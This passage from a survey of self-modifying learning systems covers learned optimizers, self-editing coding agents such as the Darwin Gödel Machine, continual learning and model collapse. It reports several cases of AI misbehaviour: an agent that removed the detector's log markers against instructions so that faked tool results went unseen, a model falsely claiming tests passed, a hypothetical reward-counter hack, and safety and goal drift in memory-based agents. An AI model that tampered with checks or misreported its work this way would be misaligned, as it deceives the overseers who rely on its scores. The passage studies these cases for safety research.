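The paper's proposals for measuring teachability don't depend on the theorem. One is to apply a fixed batch of corrections after each self-modification and measure how far the system's behaviour changes. Another is to check whether the system can unlearn a chosen behaviour within a set number of examples.

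## Experiments with update rules that are themselves learned

The one-number learner adjusted its step size with a hand-written formula. Researchers have also trained the formula itself, usually as a small neural network called a learned optimizer. A smaller group has built systems that keep rewriting their own learning procedure while they run. In both kinds of experiment, researchers can change one condition at a time and repeat the run to find out when a learned rule diverges and what stops the divergence.

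### Training the optimizer

Training a learned optimizer takes two loops, one inside the other. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, set them up like this:

1. In the inner loop, the optimizer trains an image classifier. At every step it receives information about each of the classifier's weights, such as the current gradient and averages of recent gradients, and it outputs a change to that weight.
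2. After a set number of steps, the outer loop scores the run by the classifier's average error.
3. The outer loop adjusts the optimizer's own weights, about 1,000 of them, to improve the score. Then a new run begins.

Once outer training ends, the learned optimizer's weights stay fixed. The outer loop that trains them is ordinary gradient descent with settings that people choose, so the meta-level is fixed.

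The outer loop adjusts the optimizer based on how a small change to it would affect the score. The direct way to calculate this is to trace the effect of the change through every inner step, but the calculation becomes unreliable when the run is long.

### Why gradients explode over long runs

Suppose the one-number learner uses the same step size, s, throughout, and the outer loop asks how a small change in s would affect the error after T steps. Each step multiplies x by 1 − s. If x starts at 1, the derivative of the final error with respect to s is

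−T × (1 − s)^(2T − 1)

For a single step, the derivative of the loss with respect to the learning rate is minus the dot product of the last two gradients, which Baydin and colleagues used. Over longer runs, the exponent mostly determines the derivative's size.

| Inner steps | Size of the derivative, s = 0.5 | Size of the derivative, s = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.00002 | 61 |
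| 100 | about 10^-58 | 17 billion |

At s = 0.5 the outer loop receives almost no signal, and at s = 2.1 the signal is so large that a single update could wreck the optimizer.

In a network with many weights, a table called the Jacobian takes the place of the factor 1 − s. It records how much a small change in each number in the learner's state before a step changes each number after it. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which the step stretches or shrinks small differences along particular directions. The gradient through a whole run contains products of the Jacobians of all its steps, and Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) trace the explosion to these products in *Gradients are Not All You Need*. If the largest eigenvalue is typically bigger than 1 in size, the gradient tends to grow exponentially with the length of the run. A factor of 1.01 per step multiplies a small difference by about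 10^43 over 10,000 steps.

The gradient can explode even when the learner settles. In one example from the 2018 paper, a learner descends a curve with two valleys using momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. With little momentum, it stops in the first valley. With more, it rolls through into the second, and with more still, it swings between them before settling. The final error is low in every case, but near certain values of the momentum, a tiny change determines which valley the learner ends up in. Plotted against momentum, the score therefore has near-vertical cliffs, where the gradient gives little information about which way to adjust the momentum.

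Ordinary networks behave similarly. Metz and colleagues trained a small network 100 times with Adam, a popular hand-designed rule that scales each weight's steps by the size of its recent gradients. They held all randomness fixed and varied only the step size, between 0.1469 and 0.1484. The runs stayed close at first, but within 40 steps they produced drastically different networks.

The 2021 evidence for the role of eigenvalues comes from a simulated four-legged robot, not from a learned optimizer. With one random controller, many eigenvalues were larger than 1 and the gradient grew exponentially. When Metz and colleagues divided the controller's weights by 100, the eigenvalues stayed near 1 and the gradient stayed under control. For the learned optimizer, they measured only the consequences: the score became jagged as runs got longer, and the variance of the gradient exploded at some settings.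 They picked the starting point and direction from ten candidates to make the effect visible, and many random directions gave a smooth score. This kind of chaos therefore affects only some regions of an optimizer's possible settings.

One remedy is to cut each run into short windows and follow the effect of a change to the update rule only within each window. This keeps the gradient small but can point it in the wrong direction. In 2018, Metz and colleagues used an outer loop to tune Adam's step size, starting close to the best value. With very short windows, the outer loop lowered the step size and made the results worse. The summed gradients from the short windows tended to point away from the true gradient.

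Their remedy was to smooth out the cliffs by scoring the average performance of many slightly altered copies of the optimizer. They estimated the gradient of this average in two ways. The first differentiates through the chain of inner steps. The second, evolution strategies, runs randomly altered versions of the optimizer and compares their scores, so it never multiplies Jacobians together. The outer loop combined the two estimates, giving more weight to whichever varied less. Early in training, the variance of the first estimate was about 100,000 times smaller than that of the second. By the end it was about 10^20 times larger, so the outer loop was in effect ignoring the first estimate.

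Trained with this method on runs that lengthened from 50 steps to 10,000, the optimizer learned to train small image classifiers faster than tuned hand-designed rules could. Its quality still depended on the random weights it started from. Smoothing protects only the outer loop, so the finished optimizer can still diverge on a longer run or a different network.

### Building stability into the rule

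Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, took up that second problem. They analysed a quadratic error, for which the learned part of the update is a matrix P that multiplies the gradient. To it they added a plain gradient step of size α that the outer loop does not learn. Write H for the matrix of the error's curvatures. The system is then stable, in the sense that errors do not grow, if

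- the smallest eigenvalue of P is at least −α
- the largest eigenvalue of P is at most 2 / (largest eigenvalue of H) − α

In the one-number learner, the curvature is 1 and P is a single number, p. Each step multiplies x by 1 − α − p. For stability, p has to lie between 0 and 2 without the plain step, and between −0.5 and 1.5 with a plain step of α = 0.5. The plain step doesn't widen the stable range, but shifts it to where an untrained rule is likely to be. A network with random weights may well begin with p = −0.2, which points uphill. Alone, that rule would multiply x by 1.2 at every step, or by about 9,000 in 50 steps. With the plain step added, x shrinks by 30% at every step. The shift also excludes some rules at the upper end of the range, such as p = 1.8, which is stable alone but diverges with the plain step added.

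The analysis led to an optimizer called STAR, which differs from an earlier black-box optimizer of about 200 weights in three main ways. STAR adds a hand-designed update to the learned one. Its outer training applies strong weight decay, which pulls the optimizer's weights towards zero and so limits the size of its updates. It also divides the learned update by a running measure of gradient size, so that steep problems don't produce very large steps. Both optimizers store their memory as moving averages, which can't grow by themselves.

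Harrison and colleagues trained the black-box optimizer and STAR on runs of 2,000 steps. On longer runs, the black-box optimizer diverged, while STAR kept working for almost 100 times as many steps as it was trained on. They then took a STAR optimizer that had trained only one small network on pictures of clothing and applied it to other problems, including a language model with 175 times as many weights. On four new tasks they singled out, the black-box optimizer diverged every time, while STAR kept reducing the error, provided they chose a suitable amount of weight decay.

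The proviso matters because people must still set one constant one level up, like b in the one-number learner. The tests of separate parts were also less clear than the overall result. Without the hand-designed update, outer training was generally slower and ended with worse optimizers, but on the clothing task the finished optimizers did about equally well with or without it. The division had mixed effects on new tasks. The theorem covers quadratic errors, for which going downhill always leads to the best answer, and Harrison and colleagues say it is unclear how closely the training of neural networks resembles that case.

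### What scale did and did not fix

Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google (2022) instead gave the outer loop far more experience. In *VeLO*, they used about 4,000 TPU-months of computing, the equivalent of one of Google's AI chips running for more than 300 years. They trained the optimizer with evolution strategies, scoring complete runs on a huge variety of small tasks. The resulting optimizer needed no tuning. On a benchmark of 83 small tasks, it beat Adam with a tuned step size every time, and it was more than four times as fast on about half of them.

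VeLO's failures came where a task was unlike those in its training.

| Condition | During outer training | Outside that range |
|---|---|---|
| Size of network | Few tasks with even 25 million weights | Fell behind above about 500 million weights; unstable on a language model with 8 billion |
| Length of run | At most 200,000 steps | On a chemistry task it did very well up to about 150,000 steps, but from 200,000 its results got worse in absolute terms |
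| Starting point | Always random weights | When continuing a finished run, it often diverged slowly or the error jumped |
| Kind of task | No reinforcement learning | Under one training method, a simulated robot learned only to stand still |

When VeLO, a learned update rule, was used to train a language model with 100 million weights, many runs diverged because the signals inside the network kept growing until the computer could no longer represent them accurately. Metz and colleagues stopped this by adding a small amount of weight decay, but this introduced a constant to tune, and VeLO was supposed to need no tuning.

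VeLO must be given its total number of steps in advance, a requirement that *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) lists among its caveats. It uses this number to set its step sizes and cuts the error sharply just before the end. It fails on continued runs because running past the planned end puts it in a state that never occurred in outer training. In a test on 620 tasks, continuing without any adjustment was the worst option in 52% of cases. Changing the planned total to cover both runs was the best way of continuing in 49%.

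### Giving the learned rule less to decide

More recent optimizers have worked well beyond VeLO's range with a tiny fraction of its outer training. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained an optimizer for 4.5 GPU-hours on four tasks with images of 8 by 8 pixels. It then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights without diverging, and outperformed both VeLO and AdamW, the version of Adam that most large projects use. It also stayed stable over 50,000 steps of image training, 25 times its longest run in outer training.

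Celo2 rescales every update to a standard size, which is then multiplied by a step size that a person chooses. The network controls only the direction of the step and how it is distributed across the weights. An unfamiliar input can still lead to a bad direction, but it can't cause a huge step. An earlier version, Celo, also learned how the step size should change during a run, and according to Moudgil and colleagues this was why it failed on large tasks. So part of the gain in stability came from removing the learned rule's control over the step size. The comparison with VeLO is uneven, because Moudgil and colleagues usually tried seven step sizes for Celo2 on each task but ran VeLO untuned.

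Long runs remain hard to learn from. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, point out that if every inner run starts from random weights, the outer loop trains mostly on early steps that the optimizer already handles well. Their method, ELO, saves the state in which a run reached its lowest error, just before it stalled or diverged, and starts 80% of later runs from a saved state. Used alone, these restarts destabilised outer training, because the optimizer was trained on the hardest parts of runs before it had learned to make sensible updates.

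One experiment stabilized the training of a learned optimizer by having it imitate a hand-designed update rule. At first, every inner step follows the hand-designed rule, and the outer loop scores the optimizer on how closely its proposed updates match that rule's. Halfway through training, each step is the average of the two proposed updates. By the end, the learned optimizer makes the updates alone and is scored only on task error, so it can outperform the rule it imitated.

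The table shows the percentage accuracy of two standard image networks after training with each rule. "Small black box" is the type of optimizer that diverged in the tests by Harrison and colleagues.

| Update rule | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW (hand-designed) | 75.8 | 74.0 |
| Small black box | 65.3 | 32.1 |
| Small black box with ELO | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Celo2 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1 | 76.4 |

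The small black box has the same design in both rows, so its improvement from 32.1% to 75.2% comes from outer training alone. This weakens any claim that stability has to be built into the rule's structure, although imitation is another way of bringing in hand-designed knowledge. Celo2 with ELO beat Muon, a strong hand-designed rule, on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights. Muon was best at 1.3 billion weights, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to larger models less well than good hand-designed ones.

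### Machine-discovered rules for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and its update rule determines how each experience changes its behaviour and predictions. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) described it as still an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to the field's basic concepts, such as estimates of future reward.

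In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind published a learned update rule in *Nature* that outperformed the hand-designed ones. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues ran a population of agents in many complex environments, while an outer loop used the agents' combined experience to improve the rule they all learned by. The rule also determines what the agents learn to predict. Some of these predictions turned out to reflect large rewards a moderate time ahead and how varied the agent's own choices would soon be.

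The discovered rule beat all existing rules on Atari video games, a standard benchmark. A page of *Paper Notes* (2026) on the article gives its score as 13.86, an average that excludes the best and worst quarters of the results. The rule also worked on benchmarks that were not used to discover it, including the game NetHack, and a second rule, discovered using a wider range of environments, performed even better. VeLO had failed on reinforcement learning, which was not part of its training, so this is good evidence that a learned rule can handle such noisy problems when its outer loop includes them. It is weaker evidence about self-modification, because the agents could not edit the rule or the outer loop that improved it.

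### Networks that rewrite their own weights

A neural network can also change all its own weights while it runs. The first difficulty is that a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, so it can't output a separate new value for each.

*A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) uses outer products so that a network can change all its weights without outputting a separate number for each. The network produces two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. Two lists of 100 numbers, for example, give 10,000 weight changes. The network also sets the strength of the change. The weights being changed also produce the keys, values and strengths, so each change affects how the network makes the next one.

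Repeated changes can make a network's responses grow without limit. Suppose the network responds to a certain key with 2, and the target is 10. If each update simply added half the target, the response would go to 7, 12, 17 and so on. Irie and colleagues use the delta rule, which subtracts the present response from the target and adds only the difference. At half strength, the response goes from 2 to 6, 8 and 9, and approaches 10 without passing it. This prevents one kind of runaway growth, but it doesn't guarantee that the whole network is stable, because the network also computes the target from weights that keep changing.

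The network did about as well as competing methods at learning new categories from a few examples and at playing several computer-generated games. It still uses an outer loop, in which gradient descent chooses starting weights that tend to make the network's later changes to itself helpful.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber removed that step as well, leaving only a fixed rule that gives better-scoring versions of the network more computing time. A version that damages itself scores badly and gets less time, so it is less likely to produce further versions. They also show that a self-modifying network has to reuse the same weights for many purposes, which is another answer to the counting problem. The networks learned to choose between options with unknown payoffs and to solve simple control problems, and they improved how they changed themselves. These tasks are small, and success on them doesn't show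 that selection would catch damage that takes a long time to affect the score.

### Undoing changes that do not speed up reward

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber tried to deal with damage that takes time to appear, using the success-story algorithm. A learner using it changes itself, including how it makes changes, and saves what it needs to undo each change. From time to time, the algorithm calculates the average reward per unit of time since the start and since each change still in force. This average must be higher for each later starting point. If it isn't, the algorithm undoes the newest change and checks again.

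Suppose a learner has collected 30 units of reward by time 100. It made change A at time 40, when it had 8 units, and change B at time 80, when it had 25.

| Period | Reward | Time | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since the start | 30 | 100 | 0.30 |
| Since change A | 22 | 60 | 0.37 |
| Since change B | 5 | 20 | 0.25 |

The rate since B is lower than the rate since A, so the algorithm undoes B. The rate since A is higher than the rate since the start, so it keeps A.

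A can still be undone later. If the learner has earned only 38 units of reward by time 200, its reward rate is 0.19 since the start and 0.1875 since A, so the algorithm now undoes A too. It keeps retesting changes it has already accepted, whereas most gates test a change only once, when it is proposed. It also gives early changes credit for later ones they made possible, since the reward since A includes reward earned after those later changes. Time spent on learning and checking is included in the rate, so a change that makes the learner deliberate endlessly will lower its own rate.

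Schmidhuber, Jieyu Zhao and Marco Wiering tested the algorithm in a 1997 article in *Machine Learning*. They combined it with two ways of generating changes, a search through short programs and a learner whose instructions could alter its own instructions. The tasks were mazes and similar environments in which the learner sees only a small part of its surroundings. In one of the hardest tasks, two agents had to open a door with a key before reaching a goal, and they reached it much sooner as surviving changes accumulated. The article reports that traditional reinforcement learning fails in such environments.

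The results show that a learner can improve by changing itself when something outside its control can reverse the changes, but not that every surviving change was useful. The algorithm measures only whether reward came faster after a change. If the task happened to get easier just after a useless change, that change would survive, and if the task got harder, the algorithm might undo a good one. Undoing a change also restores the learner's earlier instructions without reversing what it did in the meantime, such as driving a robot off a ledge.

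### The score stayed out of reach

None of these learners could change how its own success was measured. The outer loops minimized an error or maximized a reward that people had defined, and the success-story algorithm used reward from outside the learner. The experiments therefore test whether learning diverges, but not whether a learner preserves its goals.

These experiments show how closely a learned rule follows the score used to train it. In 2018 Metz and colleagues trained one optimizer to reduce error on training images and another to reduce error on images held back from training. The first reduced training error faster than hand-designed rules but did poorly on new images, while the second reached a lower error on new images than the hand-designed rules did. VeLO was scored only on the error at the end of a run, and Metz and colleagues warn that its error may stop falling, or even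 rise, in the middle. The first optimizer and VeLO both did well by measures that left out something people might care about, but people had made that mistake when they set the goal, and the learner did not change it.

To test goal preservation, an experimenter would have to let a learner change the score itself, then compare the results with a copy of the original, as with the one-number learner. The success-story algorithm could not replace that comparison. Suppose at time 100, after B has been removed, the learner makes a change C that adds 1 to its reward counter at every step, whatever it does. By time 200 the counter stands at 130. The reward rate is 0.65 since the start, 0.76 since A and 1 since C. Because the rate rises with each change, the algorithm keeps C.

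## Experiments with language-model agents that rewrite themselves

If a language model can program, an agent built on it can change itself without changing the model, by editing the prompts, memory, tools and control code in the harness around the model. Such agents can change far more of their own parts than the learned optimizers could, sometimes including the code that produces the evidence for their scores. Most experiments keep the model's weights frozen, but in some the model trains on data it wrote.

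### An archive of earlier versions

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs in Schmidhuber's design with tests on programming tasks. Their system starts with one coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then repeats this loop:

1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent keeps some chance of selection.
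2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a feature to add to its code.
3. The parent writes the feature, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks, and goes on to larger sets if it does well enough.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20.0%. It had gained more precise editing tools and had begun making several attempts and choosing the best. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain about a third smaller. The Two-Gate rule's validation margin is meant to guard against this kind of overestimate.

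Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The archive helps mostly because the system can return to a good version after a bad edit. Bad edits were common even in the full system, where only 51.3% of new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code. Building new agents from weaker ones as well added another 8 to 10 points. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored below their own parents, so a gate that required immediate improvement would have prevented the system from reaching it by that path. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot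 averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gap between the systems with and without an archive is unlikely to be due to chance.

Evidence that the improvements carry over to other models is mixed. When Zhang and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the harness that had evolved on SWE-bench, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% in the original harness. On Polyglot, the harness that had evolved on that benchmark raised the same model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

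### A perfect score without doing the task

In a separate experiment, the same system tried to fix a fault in its own agents. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes falsely wrote that it had run a test and that the test had passed. To detect this, the researchers' code inserted special markers into the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points for avoiding such imitations and using real tools.

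One agent scored 1.67 out of 2.0 through legitimate changes, such as removing invented tool results from its output. Another scored the full 2.0 after two edits in its lineage. It had removed the code that logged the markers the detector relied on, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The detector therefore found no invented tool results, although the model could still produce them.

The agents could neither edit nor see the scoring functions, but these functions relied on logs written by code that the agents could edit. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating happened more often when the agents could see the scoring functions. Hiding a test therefore helps, but the data it relies on also needs protection. The archive gave no protection because it ranks agents by the same score, so the cheating agent would have ranked as the best parent available.

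### Later systems that edit more of the loop

Several later systems choose better edits or better agents to modify. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, because an agent that programs well does not always produce descendants that do. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7% of a 60-task selection from SWE-bench, and another system, Group-Evolving Agents, reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

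*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent more evidence before it edits itself. In earlier systems the agent studied one failed attempt at one task. Here it may also compare its attempts at different tasks, or compare its attempt with that of an agent from another lineage. If a single defect caused failures on two tasks that each depend on five parts of the harness but share only two, the agent has two parts to inspect instead of five. With the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the Polyglot score rose from 50.8% to 93.3%, and the finished harness scored 96.9% with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists the system's score on the 60 SWE-bench tasks as 78.3%. These figures come from different models and sets of tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they show that editing a harness can produce large gains even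 with a strong model.

The Darwin Gödel Machine kept the instructions that steer self-editing fixed. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put them inside the editable program, so an agent can rewrite both how it solves tasks and how it produces new versions of itself. Agents added a lasting memory and a record of their past performance. Editing procedures that evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots also produced better agents for grading mathematics. When the researchers transferred the parts separately, the editing procedure accounted for nearly all of this benefit. This is good evidence that a system can improve the way it improves itself. The main experiments still kept the scoring and the choice of parent agents fixed, and the researchers do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

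*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) also lets the search change the evaluators. A new evaluator takes over only after it passes a check against known correct answers, which no evaluator can influence. So the regress that began with the constant b in the one-number learner ends here too with something the system can't edit.

### Learning new work in a shared harness

A benchmark stays the same while an agent improves on it. In ordinary use, new kinds of work keep arriving, and the agent has to learn them without losing earlier skills. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, tested three methods under these conditions, all with Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash as the frozen model:

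- **ReasoningBank** stores a lesson after each task. For a new task, it retrieves the one lesson whose original task has the most similar wording.
- **GEPA** rewrites a section of advice in the system prompt, which the model reads before every task.
- **Meta-Harness** lets a coding agent edit the prompt, the memory and skill files, and the control code. It keeps an edit only if accuracy improves on validation tasks of the kind the agent is currently doing.

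The agent received tasks in blocks of 50 of the same kind, and nobody told it when the kind changed. In some tasks, it queried a database; in others, it carried out a user's requests by calling software functions or did science experiments in a text-based simulation. After each block, Chen and colleagues tested the agent on separate tasks of every kind in the stream, with eight attempts at each. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original harness to the end of each stream.

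| Stream | Kinds of task, in order | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Databases on motor racing, a programmers' forum and thrombosis | 0.3 | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Workflow | Requests with details missing, complete requests | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Domain | Science experiments, complete requests, racing database | 2.6 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Compound | Forum database, racing database, requests with details missing, complete requests | 2.8 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
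| Average | | 2.5 | 3.7 | 1.4 |

A final gain can conceal large losses along the way, so Chen and colleagues split it up. For each kind of task:

plasticity = accuracy at the end of its own block − original accuracy

stability = −(interference + forgetting)

Interference is the average drop in a task's accuracy below its original level before the task's block begins. Forgetting is the drop from the end of that block to the end of the stream. The best possible stability is zero.

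GEPA's results on the workflow stream illustrate the measures. Training on requests with missing details raised accuracy on them by 15.5 points, but only 2.5 points of this gain remained by the end of the next block, so forgetting was 13 points. Accuracy on complete requests ended 6.5 points higher, with no interference. Averaged over both kinds of request, plasticity is 11.0 and stability is −6.5.

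Requests with a missing detail look almost identical to complete ones but call for opposite behaviour. The agent should ask the user for a missing detail, but the test penalises needless questions when the request is complete. Before training, the agent asked for missing details in about 5% of attempts. This rose to 29.8% after GEPA training on incomplete requests, then fell to 11.2% after training on complete requests, during which GEPA rewrote the earlier advice into its opposite.

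Advice can also disappear to make room for other material. In the topic stream, GEPA's advice about the racing database made up the whole section after the first block, 75.2% after the second and 40.2% after the third. Accuracy on that database fell from 7.5 points above the original to 3.5 above and then to 2.0 below. When the work changed in the compound stream, GEPA compressed seven sections on databases, totaling 3,386 characters, into one of 1,034 characters.

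The shared prompt also hurt performance on tasks the agent hadn't yet seen. After two blocks of database work, GEPA's prompt included instructions to explore the database and test every query. The agent then received requests with missing details and looked for information when it should have asked the user, which lowered its score by 6.8 points.

| Average over the four streams, in points | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
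|---|---|---|---|
| Plasticity | 3.3 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Stability | −1.9 | −4.3 | −2.1 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that current methods give up stability to gain plasticity. That describes GEPA and ReasoningBank well, but it fits Meta-Harness less well, because on the domain and compound streams it learned less than GEPA and also lost more. GEPA finished with the largest average gain despite the largest losses. Small differences in stability mean little, because the interference and forgetting measures count only drops in accuracy, and chance can move a score based on a few hundred attempts by a point or two.

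A system with a shared prompt can sometimes avoid forgetting. In the domain stream, where the three kinds of work had little in common, GEPA added new sections, kept all its advice on science experiments word for word, and forgot nothing about them. But the method doesn't ensure this, and in the compound stream GEPA compressed its old advice at a similar change of subject. Mixing the tasks didn't solve the problem. When all four kinds of task in the compound stream arrived in random order, GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, because advice for different tasks still had to share the limited space in one prompt.

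### Separate memories and validation gates

ReasoningBank stores lessons in a memory and leaves the prompt unchanged, so a new lesson can't overwrite an old one. This worked in the domain stream, where the agent forgot nothing. Once the memory held lessons for a kind of task, the agent never retrieved a lesson from another kind.

Storing lessons separately protects the text of each one, but the agent can still retrieve the wrong lesson. The method always retrieves something, so until a kind of task has had its own block, every lesson retrieved for it comes from unrelated work. Lessons about the first two databases lowered accuracy on the third by 3.5 points. A minimum similarity score would exclude some of these lessons, but it couldn't separate complete requests from those with missing details, because the closest match for a request scored about 0.84 (1 means identical) whether it came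 from the same group or the other one. By the end of the workflow stream, 52% of the requests with missing details retrieved a lesson from the wrong group, and the gain on them had shrunk from 12.5 points to 4.5.

Meta-Harness instead uses a held-out validation gate to decide which proposed edits to keep. On the topic and workflow streams, the gate rejected at least half of the edits, and stability stayed close to zero, at −0.3 and −0.5. When Chen and colleagues removed the gate, stability fell to −3.1 and −5.5. The gate therefore prevented damage, but the agent also learned little, with a plasticity of −2.0 on the topic stream.

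The gate fails when its validation tasks don't measure the harm. In the compound stream, Meta-Harness had learned to ask for missing details in 60.8% of attempts. During the next block, it proposed replacing this rule with an instruction to act at once. The edit improved accuracy on complete requests, the only tasks the gate checked, so the gate accepted it. The agent then asked in only 8.5% of attempts, and accuracy on the earlier requests fell by 10.2 points. This is a practical counterpart to Moser and colleagues' theorem on measured scores that rise while the true score falls. Validation tasks from every earlier block would probably have caught this edit, but they couldn't reveal harm to tasks nobody had collected yet.

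### Models that write their own training data

A model can also store what it learns in its weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT introduced SEAL, a method that trains a model to write useful training data for itself. It uses an inner and an outer loop, like the training of a learned optimizer:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", for example a list of facts that follow from the passage.
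2. Gradient descent trains a copy of the model on the self-edit.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The outer loop trains the model to write more self-edits like those that led to good answers.

After training on the passage alone, the model answered 33.5% of questions correctly. Training on self-edits raised this to 39.7% before the outer loop had run and to 47.0% after two rounds of the loop. The final result was slightly better than training on material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. On a small set of simplified visual puzzles, where the self-edit also chose training settings such as the step size, success rose from 20% to 72.5%.

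The model can choose its data and some of its settings, but not the reward or the outer loop, which people set. The reward covers only the current passage, so a self-edit is not penalised for damaging older knowledge. When the researchers applied self-edits for one passage after another, accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell. They suggested adding a penalty for this to the reward.

Later work shows that the training method affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld, Pari and Pulkit Agrawal compared models that had learned a new task equally well. Models trained by reinforcement learning on their own attempts kept more of their old skills than models trained to imitate supplied answers. The amount a model forgot correlated closely with how far its behaviour on the new task had moved from its original behaviour, which suggests choosing the smallest change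 that lets the model perform the task.

Shenfeld, Mehul Damani and colleagues used this idea in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). A copy of the model that can see a worked example acts as teacher for a copy that can't. Because the student learns from its own attempts, it changes less than it would if it copied the example directly. In their tests, one model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. This is encouraging, but people chose the skills, the examples and the update rule, so the experiment doesn't show that a model choosing its own updates would keep its old skills.

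### Repeated training on a model's own output

A model that writes its own training data may also lose the variety of its original data. Suppose a phrase occurs in 1% of documents, and a model reproduces every phrase at the same rate as its training data. If the model writes 100 documents to train the next version, the chance that none contains the phrase is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Once the phrase is missing, no later version can recover it. Rare material disappears first, and average performance may still look good.

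Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a small language model on text from Wikipedia, used it to generate a new training set of the same size, trained the next version on that set, and repeated the process. Later versions predicted real text less well and produced more and more improbable sentences. When each version also trained on 10% of the original text, the damage was much smaller.

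Whether collapse continues depends on whether the old data is kept. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing the data at every generation with adding new synthetic data to the existing data. In a simple linear model, the error from noise grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data is replaced. If the data accumulates, generation k adds only 1/k² as much error as the first, so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error. After 10 generations, the error is 10 times the first generation's if the data is replaced and 1.55 times if it accumulates. Their experiments with language and image models showed the same pattern.

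*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Elvis Dohmatob, Yunzhen Feng and colleagues, is less reassuring. In its theoretical model, even one synthetic example in a thousand can stop performance from improving as the training set grows. The two results are compatible because an error can stay bounded without falling to the level real data alone would allow. Keeping old data, like keeping an archive of old agents, prevents runaway damage but doesn't improve the new material. A filter that rejects wrong outputs can add information the model lacked, provided it is more reliable than the model.

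### Safety that erodes as skill improves

An agent can become less safe as it gets better at its job. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shuai Shao, Qihan Ren and colleagues looked for this in agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow with no attacker involved. In one case, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B accumulated memories of successful ways to complete tasks, which do not include refusing them. Its refusal rate on harmful programming requests then fell from about 99% to 54%.

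In another example, a customer-service agent learned from its records that refunds led to high satisfaction ratings, and began offering refunds that customers hadn't asked for, even though its model and original instructions hadn't changed. Telling an agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules restored some, but not all, of the lost safety. Separate memories therefore need their own safety tests, even when they prevent forgetting.

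Memories and logs can also pass one agent's mistaken goal to the next. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated hedge fund. The agents didn't edit themselves, but they continued from another agent's record, as the next version of a self-editing agent might. Each agent had a system prompt instructing it to maximise profit, but received messages from stakeholders pressing it to invest in low-emission companies. When an agent has invested its whole budget, its drift score is the share in the wrong companies, so a 20% share gives a score of 0.2.

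Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed almost no drift when it ran on its own for 30 steps. Each model then continued for 10 steps from a record in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Models that reason before answering resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. A model that keeps to its goal from a fresh start may therefore still drift when it continues from another model's record.

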